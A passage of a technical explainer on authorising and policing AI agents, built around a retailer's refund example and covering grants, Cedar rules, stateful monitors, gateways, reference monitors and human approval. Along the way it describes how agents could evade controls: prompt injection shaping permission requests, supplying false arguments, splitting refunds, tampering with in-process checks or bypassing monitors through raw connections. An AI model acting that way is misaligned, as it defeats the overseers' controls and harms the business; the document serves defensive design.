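The supervisor in this example approved the refund through the authorisation server. Many agents instead show an approval button in their own window. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues treats pressing that button as a confirmation, which the agent must not accept as sufficient authorisation. The confirmation has to lead to a grant from the authorisation server. The harness draws the button and reports the click, so a payment service that relies on that report has to trust the harness, whereas it can check a grant with the server that issued it.

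For the approval, the draft suggests an existing protocol that can send a request to the supervisor's phone, but acknowledges that it fits poorly when an agent needs approval halfway through a task. Lombardo's *Assembly Required* describes a newer proposal in which the payment service would respond to the $250 request with a signed challenge. The agent would pass the challenge to the authorisation server, which would obtain the supervisor's approval and issue a grant for that transaction only.

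The draft's scope excludes the harder step of translating a task into a request for permissions. An agent usually receives its task in ordinary language, such as "sort out the torn coat", and something has to turn this into a request to read one order and refund $250. If the model does the translating, a prompt injection can influence which permissions it requests. The server can refuse an excessive request only if it has a rule about which permissions such a task should need.

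### The IETF draft and the NCCoE project

The draft calls its overall model the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which combines existing protocols and defines no new ones. People at companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta wrote it. IETF (2026) minutes from June record that Charles Eckel, an area director, supported the work but wasn't sure that it was covered by the charter of the WIMSE working group, which handles identity for running software. The group has since adopted the draft. According to the official record for the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, a working-group version named draft-ietf-wimse-aims had replaced the original by 9 September. The draft is now a shared project of the group, but it is not yet a standard, and the group can still change any of its requirements.

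Lombardo, who works at AWS and co-wrote the draft, argues that the industry has the standards it needs and mainly has to combine them. As evidence, he points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let customers' software identify itself without permanent API keys. But Otsuka and colleagues argue that agents need an identity infrastructure designed from first principles. Lombardo's case is convincing for a retailer whose agents and payment service all use one authorisation server. It is weaker elsewhere, and his article lists four new proposals to fill gaps that the draft helped expose.

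The US government's work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on topics including auditing, non-repudiation and prompt injection. Identiverse's conference notice, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses and describes a demonstration project as planned, but the NCCoE's own page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still calls the project "potential". The NCCoE has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, but it has not yet released an example system for companies to copy.

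### Revoking a grant

If the retailer discovers that an attacker controls its service agent, it needs to cancel the agent's grants. How quickly the cancellation takes effect depends on how the payment service checks grants. Some grants carry a signature that the payment service can verify without contacting another system, which is fast, but this check doesn't show whether the retailer has cancelled the grant. If the payment service instead checks every grant with the authorisation server, cancellation takes effect at the next request, but refunds stop whenever that server is unavailable.

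Giving grants short lifetimes limits the damage a compromised agent can do when the payment service checks grants on its own. Suppose the agent holds a general grant for refunds of up to $100 each and can issue one every ten seconds. If the grant has an hour left, the agent can issue 360 refunds worth up to $36,000, compared with 30 worth up to $3,000 if it has five minutes left. The authorisation server must also refuse to renew the grant, or the agent can keep issuing refunds.

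A company can also send cancellation notices to every service that accepts its grants. The IETF draft would require recipients to stop using cached decisions once a notice arrives. The industry developed such notices for human accounts, and Lombardo describes a proposal to extend them to events such as a change in an agent's credentials.

Cancelling the case grant doesn't automatically cancel the payment grant derived from it, because the payment grant is a separate object with its own signature. The authorisation server has to record which grants came from which and cancel them together. If the payment grant always expires no later than the case grant, failing to cancel it does less harm.

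### Delegation across organisations

Suppose the courier tore the coat, and the retailer's service agent requests $250 from the courier's claims agent. The courier's authorisation server has no record of the retailer's supervisor or agents. Under the method the IETF draft recommends, the service agent exchanges its grant for a signed statement from the retailer's server. The agent then presents the statement to the courier's server, which issues a grant for the courier's systems.

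The two companies must first agree that the courier's server will trust the retailer's. The courier can then verify that the retailer's server vouched for the request, but it can't tell whether the supervisor read the complaint or whether a prompt injection caused the claim. The statement should disclose no more than the courier needs, which may mean leaving out the supervisor's name. An auditor would then need records from both companies, with a shared identifier, to connect the supervisor to the courier's payment.

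Longer chains of delegation are harder to manage. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF from August, argues that existing mechanisms were built for one organisation's systems and a few handovers, and don't adequately express, limit or verify authority that agents keep passing on. Otsuka and colleagues similarly find that OAuth handles one handover well, but that no standard for verifying longer chains is in use. If the courier's claims agent asks a third company's agent to examine photographs of the coat, the retailer may never learn of it. Even after cancelling its own grant, the retailer might not know whether that agent had stopped work.

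## Turning written policies into rules a machine can decide

A valid grant establishes who is asking for a refund and on whose authority, but the decision point must still check whether the retailer's policy allows the refund. That policy is a sentence in a handbook, so somebody has to turn it into a rule that software can evaluate.

### A refund rule in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language for writing such rules. AWS developed it and uses it in AgentCore, its service for running agents. The retailer could write its $100 limit as the first rule below. The second rule refuses refunds on orders more than 90 days old and is adapted from an example in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*.

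```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount <= 100 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d"))
    < context.system.now
};
```

The lines in parentheses specify who is making the request, which tool the agent is trying to call and what the call acts on. These two rules restrict only the tool. The condition after `when` can depend on the tool call's arguments and, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, on details from the user's access token.

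| Refund request | Matches the permit rule | Matches the forbid rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80, order 10 days old | Yes | No | Allow |
| $250, order 10 days old | No | No | Deny |
| $80, order 120 days old | Yes | Yes | Deny |

The $250 request fails because Cedar denies anything that no rule permits, which is called default deny. The request on the old order fails because one matching forbid rule overrides any number of permit rules. Cedar's evaluation order doesn't affect the result, but many firewalls apply the first matching rule, so swapping two lines can let through traffic that should be blocked. AWS has used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar's decision procedure denies by default.

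Approved refunds need a third rule, which permits a larger amount if the request carries a supervisor's approval for that order. The approval has to come from the access token or another source outside the model. AWS points out that the model can't manipulate the token's contents, whereas it writes the tool call's arguments. The 90-day rule reads the order date from those arguments, so a model that supplied the wrong date, by mistake or because of a prompt injection, would get round the rule unless the harness replaced the date with the one in the order database.

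Cedar's documentation says that each decision comes with a list of the rules that determined it and any errors. Somebody should monitor the errors, because Cedar skips a rule that fails. If the forbid rule fails because an order has no date, it doesn't forbid anything in that decision.

Cedar has no loops and keeps no memory between requests. This limits what it can express, but it lets software analyse a whole set of rules mathematically. AWS's analysis tool can find a rule that no request could satisfy, such as one that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". It also finds conflicts between rules. In one of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers, so gold customers can't get any refund.

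Open Policy Agent, a widely used alternative, is more flexible. Its language, Rego, accepts any structured data and can return more than a yes or no, such as a list of reasons or the name of a required approver. But this flexibility makes the rules harder to analyse. Rego also has no built-in convention that prohibitions override permissions or that requests matching no rule are denied, so rule writers have to add both.

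### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so if an agent is allowed to read orders and send emails, Cedar can't stop it from emailing one customer's order to another customer.

According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the defences that ship with agents mostly apply rules to individual tool calls or prompts. Such rules can miss actions that are harmful only in combination. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested their rules on 20 scenarios, some of which combined actions that looked harmless separately. The full set of rules classified all 20 correctly, but it did substantially worse without the rules about combinations of actions and about tools that behave differently from their descriptions.

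Kaptein and colleagues propose a general form for rules that take earlier steps into account. Each rule *j* is a function

π_j(A, P_i, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1],

where A is the agent's identity and registered details, P_i is its path so far, s\* is the action it proposes and Σ is a state shared by all the company's agents. The output is the probability that the action would violate the rule. An ordinary access rule is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns either 0 or 1.

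Rereading a long path before every action would be slow, so Kaptein and colleagues keep a state vector for each task, a few values that the system updates after every step. For the retailer, these might be the customers whose records the agent has read, the total refunded on the order and any approval. When the agent reads a customer's order, the system adds her to the list. It then allows emails to her and blocks emails to anyone not on the list. The running total also stops the agent from splitting a $250 refund into three payments of about $83, because the second would take the total above $100.

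If the agent spreads those payments over three separate tasks, the total has to be in the shared state, Σ. A shared total is harder to keep accurate. In the product that Kaptein and colleagues describe, updates take time to reach every running agent, so two agents that refund the same order at the same moment could both find a total of zero.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it provides no evidence of how many leaks such rules would stop or how much useful work they would block. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, the company that makes the product.

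How finely a rule tracks data matters a lot in practice. One of the paper's example rules scores any external message by the most sensitive data the agent has read during the task. A customer-service agent reads personal data in almost every task, so a strict version of this rule would block almost all of its external emails.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) attaches labels to individual files instead. In the paper's example, a coding agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory over it and tries to upload the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because the copy gave the report the inventory's "sensitive" label. The label would follow the data through any number of intermediate files. In tests on two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack it could fully trace, but it also blocked 2.3%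 of harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. These figures exclude runs involving databases or background programs, whose data Tether can't follow in detail. A retailer keeps most of its sensitive data in databases, so it would need labels there too.

Rules with memory also depend on an accurate record of what happened earlier. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* warns that an attacker may be able to write some of the trace content these rules rely on. If the retailer's system looked for the words "supervisor approved" in the conversation, a customer could satisfy the rule by typing them.

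### Combining the scores

Kaptein and colleagues combine the outputs of all the rules into one score for the proposed action:

v_i = 1 − ∏_j (1 − π_j).

The combined score is meant to be the probability that an action violates at least one rule. Suppose twenty rules each return 0.05. The combined score is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. If the retailer blocks any action that scores above 0.5, it will block this one, even though each rule's score indicates that a violation is unlikely.

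The formula is correct only if the violations are independent. Violations of one company's rules seldom are, since a single customer address in an email may trigger several rules. If all twenty violations always occurred together, the true probability of at least one would be 0.05. If no two ever occurred together, it would be 20 × 0.05, or 1. The individual scores don't determine where the true probability falls in that range. Under this formula, even accidentally duplicating a rule would raise the combined score.

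The scores also need to be calibrated, so that about 5% of actions scored 0.05 are violations. Kaptein and colleagues call calibration the central open problem and say that Kyvvu's scores currently indicate severity rather than the probability of a violation. For example, the rule about external messages divides the sensitivity of the data by the maximum possible sensitivity. An email containing moderately sensitive data might score 0.5, but this doesn't mean that half of such emails break the rule, so multiplying severity scores together doesn't produce a probability.

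The paper is inconsistent about how the score behaves as a company adds rules. When Kaptein and colleagues introduce the formula, they write that the score stays between 0 and 1 and "does not grow artificially" with the number of policies. But in their list of open problems, they acknowledge that adding policies raises the score, and that many low scores together could block an action that no single policy would. The score can't exceed 1, but the example with twenty rules shows that this limit doesn't prevent the problem.

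The retailer can avoid most of these problems by using rules that return only 0 or 1, as Kaptein and colleagues expect most rules to do. The combined score is then 1 if any rule returns 1 and 0 otherwise, just as a forbid rule overrides any permit rule in Cedar.

### What a monitor can enforce

Even a monitor with perfect memory can't enforce every rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) established the basic limit for monitors that watch a program's steps and can stop it before the next one. Such a monitor can observe only the current run and can't predict what will happen later.

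Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, rules that forbid some bad event. If a run σ breaks a safety property, some opening part of it has already done so, and nothing that follows can repair the damage:

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ.

Here Γ is the set of permitted runs, σ[..i] is the first *i* steps of σ, and τ is any continuation. Schneider's first example, which is close to the retailer's leak, is a policy that forbids a program from sending a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and stops the program if it tries to send anything in the second state.

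The $100 limit is a safety property too. The rule "Every customer with a damaged item eventually gets a refund" is not, because an agent that hasn't paid could still pay later, so there is never a step at which it has broken the rule. Adding a 48-hour deadline makes the rule a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it because, as Schneider points out, stopping a program doesn't stop time from passing. The retailer's system could only raise an alarm when the deadline passed.

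Rules about what outsiders can infer are also difficult because a monitor sees only what the agent did, not what it would have done in other circumstances. Suppose a customer asks the agent about her neighbour. Whether the reply reveals that he has placed an order depends on what the agent would have replied if he hadn't. Schneider notes that monitors can prevent such leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule, which also forbids some harmless behaviour. For example, if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having passed between them, even if the files are unrelated.

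*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed that monitors can enforce more rules if they can hold back actions and insert others. Suppose the agent must follow every refund with an entry in the accounts. A monitor that can only stop the agent can't guarantee the entry once the refund has gone through. One that can hold back actions can delay the refund until the agent requests the entry, then release both.

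This works only if the agent can continue as though the refund had already happened. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a counterexample, since a monitor can't pretend to send a message and then produce the recipient's reply. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this reasoning to agents and proves that a gate that must decide on each irreversible action before it happens can enforce strictly fewer rules than the monitors Ligatti and colleagues describe.

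Ray also finds that memory makes rules harder to analyse. If rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can always work out whether a rule set is trivial. A program can always do so for a restricted class of rules whose counters only go up, which includes daily spending caps. The retailer therefore has a reason to keep its rules as simple as the policy allows.

All these results assume that the monitor observes every relevant action. Schneider's rule about sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way a program could send a message, including obscure ones.

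### From a handbook to code

Agents need enforceable rules because giving them the written policies does not ensure that they follow them. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), coding agents violated an average of 7.7 project policies per run, and 6.6 when the researchers supplied the policies. Writing every rule by hand is slow, so several groups use a language model to translate the written policy into rules in advance. Enforcing those rules then requires no model.

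*ActPlane* (2026) describes a model that turned 607 written policies into rules in 34 minutes for $0.028 each, compared with roughly $11 for an engineer. Every rule compiled, but this shows only that the software could read the rules. Two other models cross-checked all of them to see whether they were correct, and people reviewed 100.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, examine what goes wrong when software enforces such translations exactly as written. Their compiler works in four stages:

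1. Software splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, choosing conditions from a fixed list. It makes five attempts, and the compiler keeps only the rules that most attempts agree on.
3. Software compares the proposed rules with the descriptions of the agent's tools, and repairs or rejects any that could not work.
4. Software writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

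The comparison with the tools revealed defects in 37% of the rules proposed for an airline and 13% of those proposed for a retailer. For example, the retail policy required the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could have succeeded. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate test, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

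They tested the finished rules on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies. Gemma-4-26B, an open model, played both the agent and the customer, and Llama-3.3-70B replaced it in a further airline test. A separate set of handwritten rules counted violations among the agent's state-changing actions, such as cancelling a booking:

| Tasks and model | Violations without NOMOS | Violations with NOMOS |
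|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemma | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) |
| Retail, Gemma | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |
| Airline, Llama | 86.9% (359 of 413) | 7.1% (2 of 28) |

Part of the improvement in the airline tests came from the Gemma agent making only a third as many changes with NOMOS. Even so, it completed 47.6% of tasks, up from 39.2%, although this difference could be due to chance. In the retail tests, the number of changes and the success rate stayed about the same, so the fall in violations is easier to interpret.

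The size of the reduction depends on how one reads the policy. The handwritten rules required the customer to confirm each change separately. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, the Gemma agent's violation rates without NOMOS fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the retailer. NOMOS lowers these to 2.6% and 5.3%.

The rules also missed parts of the policy and blocked some permitted actions. NOMOS extracted rules from only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy, and 21 of the 40 remaining retail violations were of two clauses it had no rule for. In the airline tests, NOMOS turned the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that also blocked cabin upgrades, which the policy allows. The handwritten rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets couldn't reveal it.

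The loss of useful work can be much greater in other settings. Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS on AgentDojo, which plants prompt injections in an agent's tasks. In some groups of tasks, the legitimate work had the same form as the attacks, and NOMOS lowered the success rate by up to 76 percentage points even when there was no attack.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates policies into Cedar. One model writes the rules, Cedar's tools check them for errors and contradictions, and other models judge whether they match the original text. The first model then revises the rules using their feedback. AWS offers a similar service and says the checks significantly improve accuracy, but gives no figures.

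Mondl and colleagues applied their rules to recorded runs of an agent that handles medical records under an 88-rule policy. Earlier researchers had written code for 23 of the policy's rules and found violations in 23% of 300 ordinary runs. The new rules would have blocked 57.7%, and Mondl and colleagues attribute the difference to broader coverage of the policy.

The figures are equally consistent with the rules blocking almost every change, safe or not. In 84 of those runs the agent tried to change a record, and the rules blocked 79 of them. A single rule that banned all changes would have scored even higher. The two policy rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before making changes. The benchmark has no safety policy, so its tasks may have given the agent no chance to do either. Mondl and colleagues did not measure whether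 an agent could still do its job under their rules, though they warn that overly strict rules lead developers to switch protection off.

### Testing and changing the rules

Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new rule in log-only mode first. The system checks real requests against the rule and records which ones it would have blocked, but lets them all through. The retailer could test a lower refund limit this way for two weeks and ask supervisors to review the refunds it would have stopped.

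A company with recorded runs can test a rule immediately. Yu and colleagues replay each rule against runs in which the agent succeeded without any enforcement. In one test, a telecoms policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the agent should send them. The rule passed every structural check, but the replay showed that it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

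The replay flags a rule only if it refuses at least 90% of such calls to a particular tool, so it can miss smaller mistakes, as it did with the airline rule that blocked cabin upgrades. Neither a replay nor log-only mode can show how the agent will respond to a refusal, for example by trying several smaller refunds. Ray also argues mathematically that once blocking changes what the agent does next, data from runs without blocking may not show how well the rule works.

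Changes to existing rules need testing too. In an AWS example, a discount rule has an exception for limited-edition products, and somebody adds a condition so that the exception applies only to orders of more than 200 units. The new rule looks stricter, but it allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule would have refused. Cedar's analysis tool compares the two versions and reports that the new one is more permissive.

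If a rule depends on stored values, such as the total already refunded, the log must record those values at the time of each decision, along with the version of the rule in force. An auditor needs both to repeat the decision.

The retailer must also decide who may change a rule. Kaptein and colleagues suggest templates, so that compliance staff can set a limit or choose which actions need approval without writing code. The finance team could then control the $100 figure while engineers maintain the rest of the rule. Since a change takes effect for every agent at once, the retailer should require a second person's approval for any change that loosens a rule. The agent must not be able to edit its rules or their stored values, which Schneider's results also require.

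### Rules that need judgement

Some policies have no obvious translation into rules that software can apply. Suppose the handbook forbids the agent from disclosing anything that identifies another customer. Software can search an email for names, addresses and order numbers, but it will probably miss "the dentist in your village who returned a wedding dress last week", which contains none of these and may still identify one person.

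Even policies that look precise can be ambiguous. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) describes an audit of policies for simulated airline and retail agents. One policy required the user to have "named" a booking. The original labels counted a booking as named only if the user gave its exact six-character code, but most users describe the trip instead. The researchers dropped this policy and one other because they were ambiguous. A company can't drop its own policies as easily, so it has to decide what they mean before anyone can encode them.

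The alternative is to ask a language model to judge each action. A model can consider meaning and context, and needs no list of forbidden phrases. In the ToolGuardian tests, a model, the logic rules and a conventional program all classified the 20 scenarios correctly, but 20 scenarios are too few to rank them. In the airline tasks, Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS with a model judge that read the whole conversation before each change. Task success was similar, but the judge increased the average running time by 74%. A weaker model did significantly worse as the judge, which matters to companies that can't send customer data to an outside provider.

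Judges also make factual mistakes. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 assess 159 actions that their handwritten rules had already classified, and the results differed on 77. In 30 of those cases, the transcript showed that the model was wrong. For example, it classified bookings made 23 hours earlier as outside a 24-hour cancellation window. The rules were wrong in 3 cases. Another 43 depended on how to interpret the policy, so a more accurate judge or set of rules would not have settled them.

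Sistla and colleagues note that judges are also susceptible to prompt injection, so text that misleads the agent may also mislead the model checking it. Ray shows how to calibrate a judge's error rate on past examples, but the resulting guarantee no longer holds if an attacker rewrites messages to avoid detection.

Every judge must also trade missed violations against false alarms. Suppose the retailer's agent sends 10,000 emails a month, of which 20 identify another customer. A judge that misses 10% of these and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest will catch 18 disclosures and block about 200 harmless emails. More than nine in ten blocked emails will be harmless, and staff who review them may stop looking carefully. A stricter threshold would catch more disclosures but block more harmless emails. Ray proves that, for a fixed set of information, there is a best trade-off that no combination of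 judges can beat. The retailer might do better by giving the judge more information, such as the order records behind the email.

A judge is therefore most useful as an addition to fixed rules. The retailer can let the judge block an email or refer it to a person, but never let it permit anything a fixed rule forbids. If an attacker fools the judge, the $100 limit still holds. Kaptein and colleagues suggest treating the judge's verdict as another step in the agent's path, so that an ordinary rule can act on it. An auditor can rerun that rule on the recorded verdict, even if the model would give a different one today.

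The retailer could also replace the vague policy with a stricter one that software can check. The new policy might let the agent email only the customer who placed the order, using templates filled in from that order's record. This would rule out the remark about the dentist, because the agent could no longer write free text, but the agent also couldn't answer questions that the templates don't cover.

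## Checking actions before they run

A well-tested rule has no effect until an enforcement point applies it. Some products put the enforcement point in a gateway outside the agent, and others put it inside the harness. Its position determines which actions it can miss.

### A refund at a gateway

Amazon's AgentCore uses a gateway. AWS's *Policy Overview* traces a refund request through it, and the retailer's $250 refund for the torn coat would follow the same steps:

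1. The harness sends the tool call to the gateway instead of the payment service. The call names the refund tool and gives the order number and amount.
2. The gateway reads the access token that came with the call, which identifies the user and may include a role.
3. The gateway combines these facts into a request for a decision: who is asking, for which tool, through which gateway and with which arguments.
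4. The policy engine evaluates every rule that applies and returns "allow" or "deny".
5. The gateway forwards the call to the refund tool or refuses it.
6. The service logs the decision in CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring system.

The engine can also run in log-only mode. AWS's *Policy Overview* lists date comparisons as unsupported, but AWS's article on Cedar uses one as an example, so the retailer should test its rule about orders more than 90 days old before relying on it.

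AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* promises consistent enforcement no matter how the developer built the agent, but the service intercepts only calls that pass through the gateway.

AgentCore can allow or deny a call, but an enforcement point could do more. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes six other responses: pause the agent, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back to an earlier state. The retailer can use a refusal to hold a refund until a supervisor approves it. The gateway refuses the $250 call, the harness asks the authorisation server for a supervisor's approval, and the agent tries again with a token that includes the approval. Modifying a request needs more care, because if the enforcement point cut the refund to $100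 without telling the agent, the agent would promise the customer $250.

### A check inside the harness

Microsoft released its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the toolkit uses extension points that agent frameworks already provide, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents. It accepts rules in Cedar, Rego or a simpler format. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) demonstrates it on a loan assistant with three tools. The toolkit's checks run in the same process as the assistant. One check allows only the tools for looking up credit scores and interest rates, so the assistant can't approve a loan.

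A check in the harness can cover tools that never use the network, while a gateway applies the same rules to every agent that connects through it, whoever wrote the harness. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) supports both approaches. A user can place it between an existing agent and its tool servers without changing the agent's code, but it then misses any tools built into the agent. A developer can cover those too by adding a few lines to the agent.

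Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, compare these positions more systematically. They list 15 routes by which a model's decision can take effect and work out which of them each position covers:

| Where the check runs | Routes checked | What it can inspect | Examples of what it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 of 15 | Arguments and metadata of calls sent through it | Built-in tools, local tool servers, direct network connections |
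| Gateway that also handles local tool servers, with direct connections blocked | 3 of 15 | The same | Built-in tools, programs the agent starts |
| Harness | 5 of 15 | Tool name, arguments, session | Direct network connections, programs that keep running after the call ends |
| Kernel (the core of the operating system) | 13 of 15 in principle | Files, network addresses, running programs | The business meaning of a call, such as a refund amount |

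Most of these counts come from reasoning about each position. The tests used 15 actions and covered only four of the 15 routes, though their results matched the predictions. In runs that combined a gateway with a harness check, every tool call was checked. The other eight actions, which included writing files and opening network connections directly, took effect unchecked. The kernel figure is an upper limit. ActPlane, which enforces rules in the kernel, checked seven of the 15 actions and missed every tool call.

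Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining a harness check with kernel monitoring. For payments, a simpler option is for the retailer to keep the payment key in the gateway, out of the agent's reach, so a script that contacts the payment provider directly fails for lack of a key. FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, can likewise withhold a credential from the agent and add it to a web request after approving the request. Withholding keys doesn't stop data leaks, though, because an agent that has read a customer's address can send it over any open connection.

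### The reference monitor

Palumbo and colleagues base their design on the reference monitor, an idea they trace to a 1972 study by James Anderson for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource. It must meet three conditions, and agent systems have trouble with each: the system must invoke it on every attempt, the programs it controls must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

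In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder named the requirement to check every access "complete mediation". Neither AgentCore nor Microsoft's toolkit can provide it alone, because it depends on what else the agent can reach. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that FORGE will block every action its policy forbids, but only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts about it. They acknowledge that an agent's code could open a raw network connection that FORGE doesn't intercept. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor from Google that writes a new policy for each task, and lists complete mediation as an assumption. These assumptions are reasonable for an agent that can only call a few fixed tools, but much less safe for one that can write and run programs.

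The gateway is better protected from tampering than checks in the harness because it runs outside the agent's process. An agent that can run code in the same process as the harness might alter or remove its checks, just as it might alter or remove logging code there. Running the agent's code in a separate sandbox would reduce this risk. In FORGE, the interception code runs alongside the agent, but a separate service evaluates the policy and verifies the agent's identity, so the agent can't gain permissions by claiming to be someone else.

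The size condition is hardest to meet for a complete product. AWS has proved properties of Cedar's small decision procedure, but the gateway around it also has to read tokens and translate requests correctly. Microsoft's toolkit has seven packages, and its more than 9,500 tests can find many faults but can't show that none remain. A language model used as a judge fails the condition altogether, because nobody can analyse it well enough to predict its answers. Sapien sometimes uses such a judge, but only to add restrictions to its fixed rules.

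### Seven places to intervene

Tallam's architecture, published in June 2026, separates a "reasoning plane", which decides whether an action may proceed, from four planes that carry out the decision through the network, identity systems, the agent's machine and data stores. It also identifies seven points in an agent's work at which the reasoning plane could intervene. For the retailer, they might work like this:

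| Point | What a check could do |
|---|---|
| Plan formation | Refuse a plan that involves reading other customers' orders |
| Context retrieval | Limit the agent's search to order 51907 |
| Tool selection | Refuse the refund tool to the marketing agent |
| Argument generation | Replace the model's order date with the one in the database |
| Action commit | Hold the $250 refund until a supervisor approves it |
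| Output return | Remove unrelated customer details before the model reads the result |
| Audit emission | Flag a record that has no approver's name |

Existing systems most often check at action commit, when the harness passes a tool call to other software, because developers can easily insert a check there. It is also the last point at which a check can prevent the action. Once the action has run, the retailer might recover a refund, but it can't unsend an email.

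Tallam argues that all seven points exist in every agent, but several are hard to separate. A typical model emits the tool's name and arguments in a single request, so tool selection, argument generation and action commit reach the harness together. A simple agent may also have no written plan to inspect. Tallam treats the text the model is about to generate as the plan, and no check can read that text in advance. The retailer can still control retrieval and filter results, since both pass through its harness.

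Checking earlier would help most with plans whose steps are harmless separately but harmful together. At action commit, the enforcement point has the refund request but little information about what the agent intends to do next. Tallam has built and tested the part that makes decisions, which takes a few microseconds per decision, but has not yet tested the full architecture with live agents.

### Delay and failure

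Fixed rules add very little delay. Microsoft reports that its toolkit completes 99% of checks in under 0.1 milliseconds. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the server, or 0.72 measured from the agent's code. Writing policies and replacing refused actions take much longer. On Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks involving office and developer software, Sapien spent an average of 148 seconds writing each policy with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average task took 679 seconds with a policy and 548 without one. Each refusal also delayed the agent by several seconds while it proposed another action.

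The retailer must decide what happens to refunds when the check stops working. Suppose its gateway works 99.9% of the time, so it is down for about 43 minutes a month. If the system blocks refunds during an outage (fails closed), customers have to wait. If it lets them through unchecked (fails open), the $100 limit doesn't apply during that time, and an attacker who learns how to crash the check can remove the limit at will.

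Tallam's architecture fails closed by default. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) uses small checks, called gates, that fail open. If a gate crashes, the system records the error and lets the action through, so that faulty gates don't block legitimate work. Failing open is sensible for an experiment but a poor choice for a payment system. The retailer could let searches of its public product catalogue fail open and make refunds fail closed.

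If a refund request times out, the payment may still have gone through, so the harness could pay the customer twice by trying again. Giving each refund a unique number lets the payment service detect the repeat and ignore it.

The control plane can also fail, and the damage can spread further because one change reaches many agents. If each decision point keeps a copy of the approved rules, refunds can continue during an outage, but new restrictions won't reach it. The copies should therefore expire after a set time.

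The same reach makes the control plane a valuable target. In AgentCore, a rule applies to every gateway connected to the policy engine, so an attacker could change the refund limit for every agent at once. Switching the engine to log-only mode would be harder to notice, because the log would still contain refusals while the gateway let the refunds through. The retailer should require a second person's approval for this switch, as it does for loosening a rule, and send an alert that the person making the change can't suppress. It should also compare refused requests with actual payments.

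### Human approval

A supervisor can use information that a rule lacks, such as a photograph that shows a different coat or a customer's identical complaint last month. An enforcement point can make sure that the request reaches the supervisor. In one FORGE test, agents researching drug side effects had to use a registration tool to get a supervisor's approval before reading a US drug database. Without enforcement, they read it without approval 40 times in 15 runs. With FORGE, they never did, and their answers were still correct in all 15 runs. Any agent that FORGE refused then registered and tried again. The rule guaranteed that approval came first, but not that anyone had considered the request carefully.

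If 2,000 refunds a month exceed $100, a supervisor who takes three minutes to review each one carefully needs 100 hours. At 20 seconds each, the work takes about 11 hours, but 20 seconds is barely enough time to open the photograph. If nearly every request is legitimate, approving them becomes a habit, and the supervisor may approve a fraudulent one.

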